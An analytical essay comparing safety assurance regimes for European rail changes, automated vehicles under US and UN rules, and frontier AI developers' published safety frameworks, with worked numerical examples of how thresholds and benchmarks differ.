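A code of practice is a written set of rules, such as a technical standard, that people in the rail industry widely recognise as controlling a hazard. If a company applies it correctly, the risk is legally acceptable and the company doesn't have to analyse it further. A reference system is one that has proved acceptably safe in use. It must have similar functions and operating conditions to the system being assessed, and it must still qualify for approval today. For hazards that neither route covers, the company has to estimate the risk, in numbers or in words, and compare it with a criterion from European or national law.

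The assessor must not tell the company which route to use. This protects free choice of method, but the assessor's position is weak in other ways. The company usually appoints the assessor, and the Safety and Reliability Society's *10 years of experience from using the CSMRA* (2021) confirms that the company can use an in-house one. If the company disagrees with part of the assessor's report, it has to explain why in writing, but it still decides whether to accept the change.

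### Two targets for electronic systems

Explicit estimates caused a problem between countries, because one country's criterion could be stricter than another's. In 2015 the European Commission added two targets to help countries recognise each other's approvals. It called them "harmonised design targets" instead of "risk acceptance criteria" to make clear that each target applies to one piece of equipment and is not a judgement on the whole railway.

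| What the failure could credibly lead to | Highest permitted failure rate | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several | 10⁻⁹ per operating hour | about 114,000 years of continuous running |
| A critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one | 10⁻⁷ per operating hour | about 1,140 years of continuous running |

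The targets apply when a failure could cause the accident without anything else failing. If another barrier could prevent the accident, the company can use a less demanding target, provided it shows that the result is just as safe. The targets cover electrical and electronic systems, including software, but not purely mechanical parts. The European Union Agency for Railways' 2017 guideline on how to apply them is 139 pages long.

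Few companies could confirm such rates by counting failures. Suppose 1,000 door controllers each run for 5,000 hours a year. They would need six years without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷, and 600 years for 10⁻⁹. Companies therefore have to calculate the rate from data on components. That doesn't work for design mistakes, such as software bugs, which can affect every unit at once, so the regulation also requires companies to follow recognised standards for preventing them.

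Once an assessor has reported on a system, an assessor in another country may not challenge the findings, provided that the system will do the same job in the same conditions and the two countries' criteria for acceptable risk are equivalent. The targets make the criteria equivalent for electronic systems, because they are normally the strictest that a country can demand. A country can set stricter targets only through a formally notified national rule, to keep its railway as safe as it already is.

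### One door controller by three routes

Suppose a manufacturer wants to replace the electronic controller that keeps a train door locked while the train is moving. The change is significant because the software is new and complex and a failure could kill someone. One entry in the team's hazard record is that a door unlocks at speed and a passenger who presses the button falls out.

A manufacturer taking the first route finds a recognised standard for train doors, which might require the door to stay locked above 5 kilometres per hour. The manufacturer designs the controller to the standard and tests the lock at a range of speeds. It doesn't have to estimate how often the lock will fail. The assessor asks whether the standard covers this hazard and whether the tests show that the design complies.

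Under the second route, the manufacturer compares the controller with an older one that has run for 40 million hours on similar trains without unlocking at speed. The new controller uses a different speed sensor, so the manufacturer can't rely on the old record for that part. It has to show that the new sensor is no less safe, either by one of the other routes or by comparison with another reference system.

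The third route requires a calculation. The controller has two channels that measure speed separately, and the door unlocks only if both report that the train has stopped. Each channel fails, wrongly reporting a stop, about once in 100,000 hours, and a test every 20 running hours finds any channel that has failed. The chance that a given channel fails between tests is 2 in 10,000, so the chance that both do is 4 in 100 million. Dividing by 20 hours gives 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, one-fiftieth of the target of 10⁻⁷.

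This result depends on two judgements. The first is that the channels fail independently. If 1% of failures disabled both at once, for instance through a power surge, the rate would rise to slightly more than 10⁻⁷ and the controller would miss the target. The regulation covers this problem with a rule that minor changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different requirements. The second judgement is that only one or two people would fall out. If a single controller operated every door on a crowded train, the accident might count as catastrophic. The target would then be 10⁻⁹, and the original figure of 2 × 10⁻⁹ would miss it.

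Whichever route the manufacturer takes, the assessor can find the same items in its documents:

| Item | Code of practice | Reference system | Explicit estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A door unlocks at speed | A door unlocks at speed | A door unlocks at speed |
| Reason for accepting the risk | The design follows a recognised standard | The controller is at least as safe as the older one | It fails less than once in 10 million hours |
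| Evidence | Tests of the lock | Service records and an analysis of the new sensor | Component data and a calculation |
| Assumption to check first | The standard covers this kind of controller | The trains and conditions are similar | Hardly anything disables both channels |

If three manufacturers each took a different route, an assessor could check whether they had found the same hazards, and whether each hazard had a requirement, evidence and somebody responsible for it. Hazard lists are fairly good for comparison, since the teams in the ASSURANCE exercise agreed much more about what could go wrong at the ammonia plant than about how often it would. The assessor couldn't say which controller was safest, because only one of the three would have a calculated failure rate and the law accepts all three routes equally.

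The routes also differ in how well they work across borders. A reference system has to qualify for approval in the country where the company wants to make the change, so an old controller that qualifies in one country may not qualify in another. An assessor in a country with harsh winters could also reasonably ask whether a door that worked in Spain would work in ice.

### A baseline for the whole railway

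A railway can be unsafe even if every controller meets its target. A train with 100 functions that each failed at 10⁻⁹ per hour would have a dangerous failure every 10 million hours on average, and many accidents have nothing to do with electronics. European law therefore has separate measures for whole countries. National reference values limit the risk in each country to groups such as passengers, staff and people at level crossings, based on that country's past accidents. Common safety targets set outer limits for every country. In these measures, a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death.

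Each country's reference value comes from its own record, so comparing the country against it mainly shows whether that country is getting worse. This fits the directive's aim of maintaining safety while Europe's railways joined up. But the verdicts don't rank countries, because a very safe railway can exceed its reference value while a more dangerous one stays within its own.

Britain also has a shared estimate of where its rail risk comes from. The Safety Risk Model belongs to the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body set up after the Ladbroke Grove crash. It combines accident records with models of how accidents develop, and estimates how much each of more than a hundred kinds of hazardous event adds to the national risk. A train operator can start from these figures and adjust them for its own routes. If two operators' estimates differ, a reader can compare their adjustments.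 But an error in the national model carries over into every estimate based on it.

Even with good national figures, the unit can decide the ranking. The Department for Transport's figures, mostly averages for the ten years to 2001, compare passenger deaths by different kinds of transport:

| Passenger deaths per billion | Rail | Air | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres | 0.4 | 0.01 | 2.9 |
| Journeys | 10 | 23 | 39 |
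| Hours | 21 | 5 | 120 |

Flying was forty times safer than rail per kilometre but more than twice as dangerous per journey.

### How the method has worked

The main evidence comes from Jovicic's *Report on the Return of EXperience (REX)* (2018), a review for the European Union Agency for Railways. The agency sent questions to 115 national regulators, certification bodies and independent assessors, and 38 replied. The law required the national regulators to help, but the agency had no power to make them, and more than half didn't reply.

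Jovicic found that companies called only 2% to 5% of changes significant, and only those changes would go to an independent assessor. Jovicic reports that companies were classing almost everything as "non-significant" to avoid the formal process and the cost of an assessor, although a low share isn't wrong in itself, since most changes to a railway may well be minor. Some companies also feared that outsiders would see their internal problems, even though assessors have a duty of confidentiality. The written justifications were usually very poor or missing altogether. More than half of those who replied were assessors, who earn fees from significant changes and so had some reason to complain, but that is less likely to explain the missing justifications.

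Different people in the same company could also reach different decisions about the same change. This is a serious weakness, because step 2 determines whether the later steps happen. Companies still have to control the risks of a non-significant change, as the Safety and Reliability Society points out, but nobody independent has to check that they have. There is also no assessor's report for another country to accept.

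Companies also used the three routes unevenly. Many were more used to following rules than analysing risk, and they relied on standards and codes of practice for changes to procedures and organisation, often to justify calling a change non-significant. Large manufacturers had more experience of estimating risk because of an older European rail standard. Some former state railways thought the new method duplicated that standard. Small companies had fewer staff and often paid consultants to apply the method, so they learned little from it. A few, however, produced very good assessments without unnecessary paperwork.

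The review concluded that only a small minority of companies understood the method well and applied it correctly. In *Lessons learned from 10 years of using the CSM for risk evaluation*, Jovicic (2021) took their success as proof that the method works and thought the others needed training and time, but still advised against revising the law too soon. The success of a few large companies shows that the method is workable, but not that most companies can apply it.

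By 2025 the agency had changed its position on the law. Michiels and Spanhoff (2025) write in *CSM Review vision document* that after 20 years of European legislation, the industry still struggles to apply the risk standards behind the method. They want to revise the regulation to remove room for interpretation but keep the risk assessment process.

The loophole at step 2 has already narrowed for new vehicles. The Czech Rail Authority says an assessor's report should now always accompany an application to authorise a vehicle, whether or not the company considers the change significant.

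The agency also hopes to get better data from a planned common method for assessing safety performance, which would give every operator the same names for types of event and a shared reporting system. An assessor could then check a company's estimate of how often doors unlock at speed against what had happened on other railways. The Commission had still not adopted the method in December 2025, when eleven rail associations sent officials their *Sector stakeholder view on the forthcoming adoption of the CSM ASLP* (2025).

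## Automated vehicles: from open self-assessment to required safety cases

European rail law limits the ways a company may justify a risk and requires an independent assessor to check any significant change the company makes. American federal policy on driverless cars began with neither control. Since 2017 the federal government has invited developers to describe their safety work in whatever form they like. Congress is now considering a compulsory safety case, and in June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules that require one. Both would still let each developer decide much of what "safe enough" means.

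### The voluntary self-assessments

In September 2017 NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, published voluntary guidance that named 12 safety areas, such as detecting objects, recording data and educating customers. A developer can use a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA) to explain how it handles each area, and NHTSA links to the document from an index. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice about renewing the scheme, explains that each company chooses its own layout and wording and doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. Some states may consult the documents when deciding on permits.

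NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* contains an example for only one of the 12 areas, protection in a crash. It suggests that the developer of an imaginary four-seat vehicle summarise its crash simulations and physical tests, along with its benchmarks for them. It doesn't specifically call for results, so a developer could follow the template without revealing how the vehicle performed.

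NHTSA estimates that writing a self-assessment takes a company 600 hours, or about 15 weeks of one person's time, and costs roughly $70,600. It allots 90 of those hours to validation, the evidence that the system works, and 85 to explaining how the vehicle will obey federal, state and local laws.

In October 2024 NHTSA counted 59 companies developing or running automated driving systems in the United States. Only 27 had ever published a self-assessment, and that total included four dead links and two web pages with no structured document. NHTSA expects about four new self-assessments a year. It now lists 26 companies in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index and warns that a listing doesn't mean federal approval. It also names nine companies whose links no longer worked, including Uber, Lyft and Argo AI, so anyone comparing what those companies promised with what they did has to find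 the documents elsewhere.

### Brochures and longer brochures

Critics attacked the scheme within months. In early 2018, when only Waymo had published a self-assessment, Consumer Watchdog's *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* said that Waymo's document read "more like a marketing brochure" than a detailed safety analysis. The Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress*, written during the Covid pandemic, was more favourable. By then 19 companies had published self-assessments, and the centre thought these had generally become more informative. It called BMW's one of the most thorough so far.

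BMW's document shows why more information doesn't always help an outsider. It describes a "Level 3" system, which drives by itself on some roads but needs the person in the driver's seat to take over when asked. To check such a system, a reader needs to know what the company measured, what result counts as a pass, what data it has, and who else has checked them. BMW's measure, the time the driver gets to take over, was clear enough, but the company gave that time only as "several seconds". It supported its approach by mentioning "numerous studies" with people new to automated driving.

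At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 87 metres in three seconds and 290 metres in ten. A driver who needs seven seconds to put down a book and understand the traffic would be safe with a ten-second warning but not with a three-second one. Both warnings are arguably "several seconds", so no test could show BMW's statement to be false. According to the Eno Center, other companies' self-assessments hadn't specified a handover procedure either.

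The two views of the documents are compatible. NHTSA doesn't know of any company that has updated its full self-assessment, although two have added appendices. Any improvement has therefore come mainly from newcomers writing better documents, while the older documents describe technology that may have changed a great deal. BMW now appears in neither of NHTSA's lists.

When NHTSA renewed the scheme, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked that each company explain where it would publish its crash and mileage data, so that others could test its claims. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, asked NHTSA to make the documents compulsory and evaluate them continually. NHTSA replied that the renewal didn't cover changes to the 2017 guidance. The scheme now runs until April 2028.

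### The safety case in the SELF DRIVE Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would replace this freedom with a duty. Representative Bob Latta introduced the bill on 5 February 2026. It would ban a manufacturer from selling an automated driving system without first developing a safety case. The main claim would be that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". Every safety case would have to include:

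- a description of the hardware and software, including sensors and backups
- the conditions the system can drive in, known as its operational design domain
- the engineering methods behind it, including every hazard analysis
- an analysis of its safety performance, with the acceptance criteria the manufacturer used
- an explanation of how it anticipates and responds to a possible crash
- a description of any system that warns other road users when the vehicle makes an emergency stop
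- an explanation of how it meets a list of competencies.

The competencies include recognising the limits of the vehicle's operational design domain, responding to pedestrians and cyclists, coming to a safe stop when necessary, and obeying traffic laws. The list also includes a plan for dealing with cyberattacks.

This approach would standardize the structure of safety cases but not the methods. Any two safety cases would cover the same subjects, which nobody can count on with the self-assessments. But each manufacturer would choose its own acceptance criteria and only have to disclose them. Developer A could count injury crashes and developer B could count simulated scenarios, and both could conclude that their risk was reasonable.

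The bill requires NHTSA to issue a safety standard by 30 September 2027, making a safety case mandatory for each version of the driving system. That would stop A from relying on miles driven with old software unless it could explain why those miles still count. But the bill doesn't define "version". A company that changes its software every week would have to write 52 safety cases a year or decide for itself which changes are too small to create a new version. European rail companies had a similar choice and called nearly all their changes non-significant.

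Nobody outside the company would have to approve or even read the safety case. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of an earlier draft, explains that manufacturers would certify themselves, as they already do for ordinary cars. NHTSA could demand to see a safety case, but the bill doesn't require publication or an independent assessor. This would only partly meet Hopkins's condition that a company make its case to a regulator that can reject it, because NHTSA could object only after the cars were on sale.

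The bill would also limit state law. A state couldn't ban the sale of a driverless car if its manufacturer had developed a safety case of the required kind, and couldn't require its own reports of serious crashes. States would keep their powers over traffic laws, registration, inspections and insurance, and injured people could still sue. Sidley thinks the bill would override much existing state and local regulation, but that states might still be able to withdraw a vehicle's permission to operate. The weak point is that a state would lose its power to ban sales once the manufacturer had written the safety case, even if nobody had checked it.

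### Objective standards and words like "appropriately"

American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, and Sidley notes that courts enforce this strictly. Existing standards mostly set measurable limits. The bill's competencies instead use words such as "sufficient", "appropriately", "likely" and "unambiguously". Sidley adds that reasonable manufacturers and regulators may disagree about what these words mean. Such a disagreement could become serious if NHTSA rejected a safety case because it didn't believe the system met a competency.

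BMW's handover time is an example. The bill would require a Level 3 system to give the driver "sufficient lead time" to take over. The table compares that wording with two alternatives NHTSA could write, using an invented limit.

| Possible rule | What an inspector could establish |
|---|---|
| The warning must give sufficient lead time | Whether the inspector agrees with the manufacturer's judgement |
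| The safety case must state the shortest warning in seconds, and how many test drivers took over in time | Whether the figures are there and match the test records |
| The warning must come at least 10 seconds ahead | Whether the car gives 10 seconds in a test |

The bill lets NHTSA set "objective content requirements" for safety cases, which would allow the second kind of rule. An inspector could enforce that rule without much argument, and two manufacturers' figures would be comparable if NHTSA also defined when a driver has taken over. But a manufacturer could comply by reporting a very short warning. The third kind of rule resembles existing American standards, but NHTSA would have to know that ten seconds was right for every car and road.

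NHTSA could write such limits later, because the bill also lets it define or modify the competencies. But the bill doesn't require it to, and Sidley reads NHTSA's power over content as covering which topics a safety case must address, not how well the vehicle must perform. Until NHTSA set limits, it could easily penalise a manufacturer for omitting a section but would have trouble penalising one for a weak argument.

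### Where the bills stand

On 8 February 2026, three days after Latta introduced the bill, a replacement text appeared in the name of Representative Bilirakis of Florida. This text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), makes several changes to the bill.

| | Bill as introduced | Replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The system will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury | The system "meets the need for motor vehicle safety" |
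| Safety management system | Not mentioned | A safety case may describe it |
| Safety checks on updates | Not mentioned | A safety case may explain them |
| Monitoring in use | Not mentioned | A safety case may describe it |
| State powers | Traffic laws, registration, insurance and others | The same, plus powers over the operation of vehicles that don't concern the driving system itself |

The new main claim may matter less than it seems, because American law already defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk. The optional sections matter more, because two manufacturers could both comply even if only one explained how it checks updates or what it does after a near miss. A reader couldn't tell whether the other had no procedure or just hadn't described it. UL 4600 addresses this by requiring developers to justify most omissions.

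Members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 12 to 11 on 10 February to advance the bill (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). This was evidently a subcommittee vote, since 48 members voted on another bill when the full committee met in May (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). Debbie Dingell, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, but still expected the two parties to agree on a law eventually. Brooks (2026), of the Center for Auto Safety, had told the subcommittee in January that some of the vehicle bills before it were "anti-consumer gifts to industry".

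The full committee had still not reached bipartisan agreement by mid-June, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Its leaders hoped to add the bill to a larger transport package. Another House committee had voted 62 to 2 for a bill that would require safety cases for driverless trucks and buses, showing that the vehicle performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. A company that used the same driving system in trucks and taxis might therefore have to argue for two different claims, and only the claim for trucks would involve a specified comparison.

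Without waiting for Congress, the government has been working on new requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported in July 2026. NHTSA has also begun to update its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The public can comment until at least July 2027.

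### Two sets of UN rules

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. There are two versions with much the same technical content because countries approve cars in two ways, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation 185 is for places where an authority approves each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It binds those that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each member decides whether and how to put it into national law.

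The binding version isn't in force yet. According to United Nations (2026) legal records, the UN notified the participating countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

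Under both versions, a manufacturer has to do five things:

1. **Run a safety management system.** It must cover the vehicle's whole life, from design to use on the road, with regular internal and external audits.
2. **Test in several ways.** The manufacturer combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and shows that each test environment is credible.
3. **Write a safety case.** It must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
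4. **Monitor the vehicles in use.** The manufacturer investigates safety problems, reports them to the authorities and learns from them.
5. **Record data.** Each vehicle stores safety-related data in a standard format that investigators can retrieve.

The second duty would affect developer B because B has given no evidence that its simulator is accurate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the authorities would judge whether a simulator is suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.

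Suppose an authority picked 20 of B's scenarios at random and ran them on a track. If the simulator gave the wrong answer in 10% of scenarios, the authority would have an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake. If it was wrong in only 1%, the chance would be 18%. A test this short would probably expose a simulator that is often wrong, but not one with rare errors, and rare errors matter a great deal if crashes are also rare.

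### What the UN rules fix and what they leave open

The Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum in March that the rules relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). The driving requirements are mostly qualitative. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and it must try to reduce the severity of a crash it can't avoid. Sidley notes that the template contains no objective, quantitative performance requirements, so the United States would face the same problem with it as with the SELF DRIVE Act. In its request for public comments, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked about conflicts with American standards, among other questions. AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run American motor vehicle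 departments, supported the draft's preference for performance over prescription.

A separate guidance document explains how to apply the rules. Summaries of the drafts on GlobalAutoRegs show that the drafters left much to the manufacturer.

| Subject | What the rules fix | What the manufacturer decides, with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Level of safety | At least that of a competent and careful human driver | How to define that driver and make the comparison |
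| Scenarios | They must cover reasonably foreseeable conditions | Which scenarios to use, and how many |
| Tests | Simulation, track and road | How much of each, and whether to use an accredited laboratory |
| Monitoring | Reports on defined kinds of event | Which other indicators to follow |

The guidance could have gone further. An early draft on handing control back to a driver mentioned the number of people in the tests and statistical methods for choosing it. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed removing both and instead encouraging manufacturers to justify their choice of scenarios. But the number of people matters. If 20 test drivers all take over in time, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of drivers would fail to do so. If 300 all take over in time, that limit falls to 1%. Another Commission proposal from the same day encourages manufacturers to justify the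 number of participants in their user tests with a calculation, which would at least let an outsider see how strong the evidence is.

The drafters are still settling other definitions. The driver must be "suitably engaged" before the system hands over control. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group proposed that this include being in a position to operate the controls and having responded properly to the request. Britain listed requirements in the regulation that have no specific way to assess them, and assessments that have no matching requirement. Two authorities could therefore check the same safety case differently, or one could skip a point that the other examined.

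This matters because an approval in one country counts in others. Switzerland asked in January whether the rule on the competence of approval authorities also covers authorities that receive another country's approval. Britain answered that the rule covers only the authority that grants the approval. A manufacturer could look for the most lenient authority, much as a few Flemish companies asked a second expert for a lower risk figure. The countries have at least set up a workshop to compare how they apply the rules, which first met in October 2026.

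The Commission has also studied indicators that might become common measures. Its researchers tested how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving, using recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a random crash was compared with a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time, and the time left before a collision did so about 83% of the time. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a regulator could use such measures to judge a new software version sooner. But someone would first have to show that these measures also predict crashes for automated systems, which may drive safely with gaps that would be dangerous for a person.

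### How good is a competent and careful driver?

The competent and careful driver sounds like a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. How much stricter it is depends on the method used to define that driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance would have manufacturers explain their definition. They could use different approaches or combine several, and no single approach "is presumed better".

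Developer A might start with crash statistics. Human drivers in its city have one injury crash per million miles. Suppose impaired drivers cause a quarter of these crashes but drive only 5% of the miles. The other drivers then have about 0.79 injury crashes per million miles. A's observed rate is 0.5, but with 95% confidence A can show only that its true rate is below 0.85. A would pass against the average driver but fail against the careful one. To pass against the careful driver, it would need to drive more miles or find a reason to remove fewer drivers from the benchmark.

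Developer B might use a computer model of a careful driver, and claim that its cars avoid every crash the model avoids. The result depends on how quickly the model reacts. At 30 miles per hour, a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes hard stops in about 23 metres. One who takes 1.5 seconds needs about 33. If a pedestrian steps out 28 metres ahead, only the quicker-reacting model stops in time. A car that hit the pedestrian would fail against that model, but B could excuse the crash under the slower one by arguing that a careful driver would have hit the pedestrian too.

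Both approaches are reasonable, and an authority could ask A how it identified impaired drivers and B where its reaction time came from. But it couldn't tell from the results alone whether A and B had met the same standard. Specifying the reaction time and which drivers to exclude from the statistics would remove much of the problem without forcing either developer to adopt the other's method.

### National rules with more detail

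Some governments specify more than the UN does. Existing European Union rules for approving automated vehicles set parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging a manufacturer's results, especially those from simulation. Two manufacturers testing how their vehicles respond to a car cutting in from the next lane therefore start from common assumptions about how that car behaves. China's representative said in January that its national regulation builds on the UN template but adds more detailed provisions to fit its own system.

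Britain is expected to follow the UN rules when it approves vehicles. Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation* that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds British requirements for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and supervising vehicles in use, but secondary legislation has yet to supply much of the detail. The Act uses nearly the same benchmark as the UN, a careful and competent human driver. The British engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposed that companies submit a safety case report to the regulator. This would leave them free to use other ways of assuring safety. The report would cover the vehicles and their operation, the safety analysis, the tests and the management system, and would include an argument that this evidence is sufficient.

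California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and full deployment. Under the rules in force in early 2018, companies testing there had to report each crash within 10 days and publish a yearly list of "disengagements", occasions when the technology failed. Consumer Watchdog said that much of what the public then knew about driverless cars came from these reports. Every company had to report the same kind of event, but the count depended on where the cars drove, as crash rates do, and a cautious safety driver who took over early could make a good system look worse.

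## Frontier AI: what developers' own safety frameworks let an outsider compare

The new UN rules nominally give every driverless car the same benchmark, but developers of frontier AI share no such benchmark. Each company writes its own safety framework and chooses the dangers, thresholds and safeguards in it. California and the European Union now regulate these documents but leave most of the choices to the companies.

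### How a framework works

A framework links a danger to a decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this for biological weapons in five steps:

1. **Threat.** OpenAI describes how a model could cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One such threat is a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon.
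2. **Capability threshold.** OpenAI works out what a model would have to be able to do to create that risk. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices enough help to create a known biological threat.
3. **Evaluation.** Testers run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that the model may have reached the threshold. It can then order slower studies, such as laboratory experiments.
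4. **Safeguard.** If the model has reached High, OpenAI must protect it against theft and misuse before release, for example by monitoring users and training the model to refuse.
5. **Decision.** An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation to the chief executive, who decides.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have since made the same promise. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

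### What the twelve frameworks share

METR looked for nine elements in each framework.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
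| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Eleven of the twelve also cover biological weapons. The exception is Cohere, whose framework concentrates on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination.

These counts show which subjects the companies address, but companies can use the same word for different things. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a level called "Critical". Microsoft would give that level to a model that made it much easier for someone with little skill to make and use a known biological weapon. OpenAI would rate the same model only High, because it reserves Critical for new kinds of threat and for models that can make a weapon without human help.

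Companies also disagree about whether a threshold should be a number. Microsoft describes its thresholds in words because it wants flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. xAI and the start-up Magic rely more on benchmark scores. An outsider can check a score more easily than a description, but the score is useful only if it predicts what an attacker could do with the model.

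### Three companies and one biological threat

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have two thresholds that apply to biological weapons. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Helps people with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
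| Higher threshold | Lets a well-funded team design and use a new weapon without one of the world's few leading specialists | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new one without human help | Helps people with low to medium resources, adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Baseline for measuring the help | The best AI models of 2023, for the higher threshold only | Tools available in 2021, for the lower threshold only | A world without generative AI |
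| What follows at the lower threshold | Keep or improve existing filters, access controls and security | Add safeguards before release and protect the model against theft | Assess the remaining risk before release |
| What follows at the higher threshold | Extend those protections to more kinds of use, and advise governments on the threat | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Add a safety case, with stronger security recommended |
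| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses | The "appropriate governance function" |

Some differences are only in wording. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background, and OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so testers could recruit much the same students under either framework.

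Other differences could change the verdict. The next table applies the published wording to four invented models.

| What the model can do | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a biology graduate make and spread a known germ that could kill hundreds of thousands | Lower threshold | High | Probably the higher threshold |
| Help the same graduate make and spread a known poison that could kill a few dozen | Neither threshold | High, if one reads the wording literally | Possibly the lower threshold |
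| Make a known, regulated germ in an automated laboratory, and explain to a graduate how to spread it | Lower threshold | Critical | Probably the higher threshold |
| Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new germ, but not spread it | Probably not the higher threshold | Critical | Depends on the expert's resources and the expected harm |

OpenAI would have to halt further development of the third model until it had specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic would have to keep protections that it already has. Their responses could differ this much even if they agreed completely about the model's abilities, because OpenAI treats removing the need for a human laboratory worker as a new level of danger and Anthropic's biological thresholds don't.

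Google's higher threshold is the hardest for an outsider to apply. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. On average, that adds ten deaths a year. Readers could disagree about whether this is harm at severe scale, depending on whether they judge by the ten expected deaths or by the size of the attack. Google doesn't give a number that would settle the question.

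The choice of baseline can also affect the result. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 20% with the best AI model of 2023, and 35% with a new model. The new model adds 25 percentage points over the 2021 tools and 15 over the 2023 model. If a company treated 20 points as significant help, the new model would meet that threshold only against the 2021 baseline.

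### The evidence that triggers a threshold

None of the three frameworks gives the test score at which the company would act on a biological threat. OpenAI sets its scores in advance but doesn't list them in its framework. Google sets "alert thresholds" a little below its higher thresholds, so that a model doesn't cross a higher one unnoticed between assessments. It doesn't give figures for the alert thresholds either. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024 because its most accurate ones changed too often. It now expects a developer to make a strong argument for safety, and concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

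Outsiders can learn more from what companies publish about particular models. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests, including one on troubleshooting virology experiments and one on predicting how a protein functions. A reader could compare that list with another developer's. But OpenAI decides by making a "holistic judgment" that considers how reliable the tests are as well as the scores.

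The burden of proof can matter as much as the test result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet legal requirements, explains that the company has treated some models as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. Given the same ambiguous result, a company with that policy would add safeguards that a company waiting for proof would not. A regulator could remove this difference, without choosing which tests developers use, by requiring every developer to act unless it can rule the danger out.

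### When a verdict depends on competitors

All three companies may take their competitors into account when they decide how much risk to accept. Google can consider whether other public models have the same abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case releasing its own may add little risk. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The same model could therefore fail at first and pass later because of something a competitor did in the meantime.

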